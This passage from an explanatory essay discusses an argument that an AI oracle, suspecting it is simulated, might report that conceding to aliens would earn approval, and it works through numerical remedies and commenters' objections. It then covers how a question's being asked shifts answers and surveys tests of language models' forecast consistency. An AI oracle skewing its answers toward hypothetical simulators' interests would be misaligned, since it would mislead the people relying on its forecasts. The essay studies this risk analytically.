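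By ordinary reasoning, humanity would win the war and the president would approve. But the oracle considers that it may be in a simulation. Simulating only an oracle and what it observes takes little compute, so millions of simulated oracles might face this question for every real one. Somebody might run these simulations to influence real oracles, which cannot tell whether they are simulated. If the simulators' values are closer to the aliens', they could show the oracle an approving president after a concession and a disapproving one after a war. The oracle then answers that conceding is more likely to earn approval.

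To put numbers on this, suppose the president would really approve of war with probability 0.9 and of concession with probability 0.2. If the oracle gives a probability s to being in such a simulation, its answers are

war: 0.9 × (1 − s)

concession: 0.2 × (1 − s) + s

Concession gets the higher answer once s exceeds about 0.41. When s is 0.99, the answers are 0.009 for war and 0.992 for concession, although war is still the better choice in every real case.

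The post's remedy is to ask for expected values instead of probabilities of approval. The real decision affects vast resources and the simulated one affects almost nothing, so suppose the real one matters a million times as much. If s is 0.99, war then scores 0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 9,000, and concession about 2,001. The rare but important cases now determine the answer, because the asker has in effect replaced a poor measure of U with one that reflects the stakes.

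This remedy requires someone to decide how much each possible world matters. One commenter objected that the calculation also needs prior probabilities for those worlds, and those probabilities are the source of the difficulty. Another suggested designing the oracle to answer its makers accurately in the real world and ignore its performance in simulations. *Conditioning Predictive Models* expresses a similar hope for a model that predicts only a specific physical source of data. It says extra conditions in the prompt probably wouldn't help, because anything they describe could also happen in a simulation.

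Other commenters rejected the argument's premises, saying that an oracle may have no way of knowing what simulators want and that those who favour humanity could run simulations too. The author gave a speculative reply: the oracle needs only a little information about the simulators' values, and any simulators would benefit if humanity gave power to an AI that served them. The author agrees that training is unlikely to produce such oracles and says the argument probably doesn't matter in practice, at least for now.

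### When the question is a clue

The fact that someone asks a question can change its answer in much more ordinary cases. Suppose a friend who bought one of ten million lottery tickets asks, "What is the chance that I've won?" Before your friend asked, the chance was one in ten million. But winners are more likely to ask. If half of all winners would ask, compared with one in 1,000 non-winners, the chance rises to about one in 20,000.

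An adviser who reasons this way reports P(event | somebody asks about it) instead of P(event). Only one ticket can win, but if the adviser did this separately for every ticket, the probabilities would add up to about 500 because each answer uses different evidence. Dividing them all by 500 would fix the total here, but not if some questions were more revealing than others.

A funder who asks only about one obscure project reveals that somebody considers it promising, so the adviser may raise its estimate of the project. Traders might draw the same conclusion when a company opens a market on an unusual proposal. Asking the adviser to ignore what the question implies helps little if people who do have information about the project would make the same request.

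Someone with a fixed list of options can ask about each one in the same words. Someone with a single question can hide it among, say, 999 others generated at random, so that being asked any one of them reveals very little. The drawback is that the AI has to answer all 1,000 questions to provide the one answer needed.

### Whether models' forecasts fit together

Several recent tests ask whether language models' probabilities are consistent with each other. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the law of total probability:

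P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

The sum runs over every possible value of an unknown z, which the models had to infer from records in the prompt. Potash tested seven models on the same 1,590 prompts, with an exact correct probability for every question. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average discrepancies of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, or 2 and 3 percentage points near a probability of 50 percent. Longer reasoning did not predict better consistency. The most consistent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

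One group of questions covered P(y | do(x)), the probability of a result if someone imposed an option. The models nearly always passed a simple check that this probability matched the average over background conditions, weighted by how common each condition is. For the hospital, the same calculation gave surgery a value of 4.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures how consistent language models' forecasts about the stock market are. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit against someone whose probabilities are inconsistent, and the size of that profit measures the inconsistency. The models differed more in consistency than in accuracy, and more consistent models tended to be more accurate. Forecasts with complicated logical connections were less consistent, even for models that did well on simpler ones.

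These measures are much less informative about rare options. Suppose an option has a prior of 0.001 and succeeds 10 percent of the time, but a model puts its success rate at 90 percent. The law of total probability multiplies this error by the prior, so the overall success rate changes by only 0.0008. If that rate is near 50 percent, the discrepancy is about 0.003 in log-odds, roughly 1/25 of the average for the most consistent model. A Dutch book based on this error would guarantee a profit of only 0.08 cents per dollar staked, provided the model's other probabilities were correct.

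*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests conditional forecasts directly, by checking whether P(a) × P(success | a) equals P(a and success). The check allows for random noise in the forecasts. As the prior P(a) shrinks, the discrepancy caused by a wrong success rate shrinks in proportion to it, but the noise shrinks only in proportion to the prior's square root. The discrepancy from the 90 percent error is therefore almost 30 times smaller, relative to the noise, at a prior of 0.001 than at 0.5.

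Researchers could test rare conditions by using artificial cases like Potash's and lowering an option's prior from one half to one in a million while keeping its true success rate fixed. They would then score the model's conditional forecast without multiplying the error by the prior. If the forecast changed as the option became rarer, they could repeat the question and add that a lottery had chosen the option. If the forecast then improved, that would suggest the model had been inferring unusual circumstances to explain the choice.
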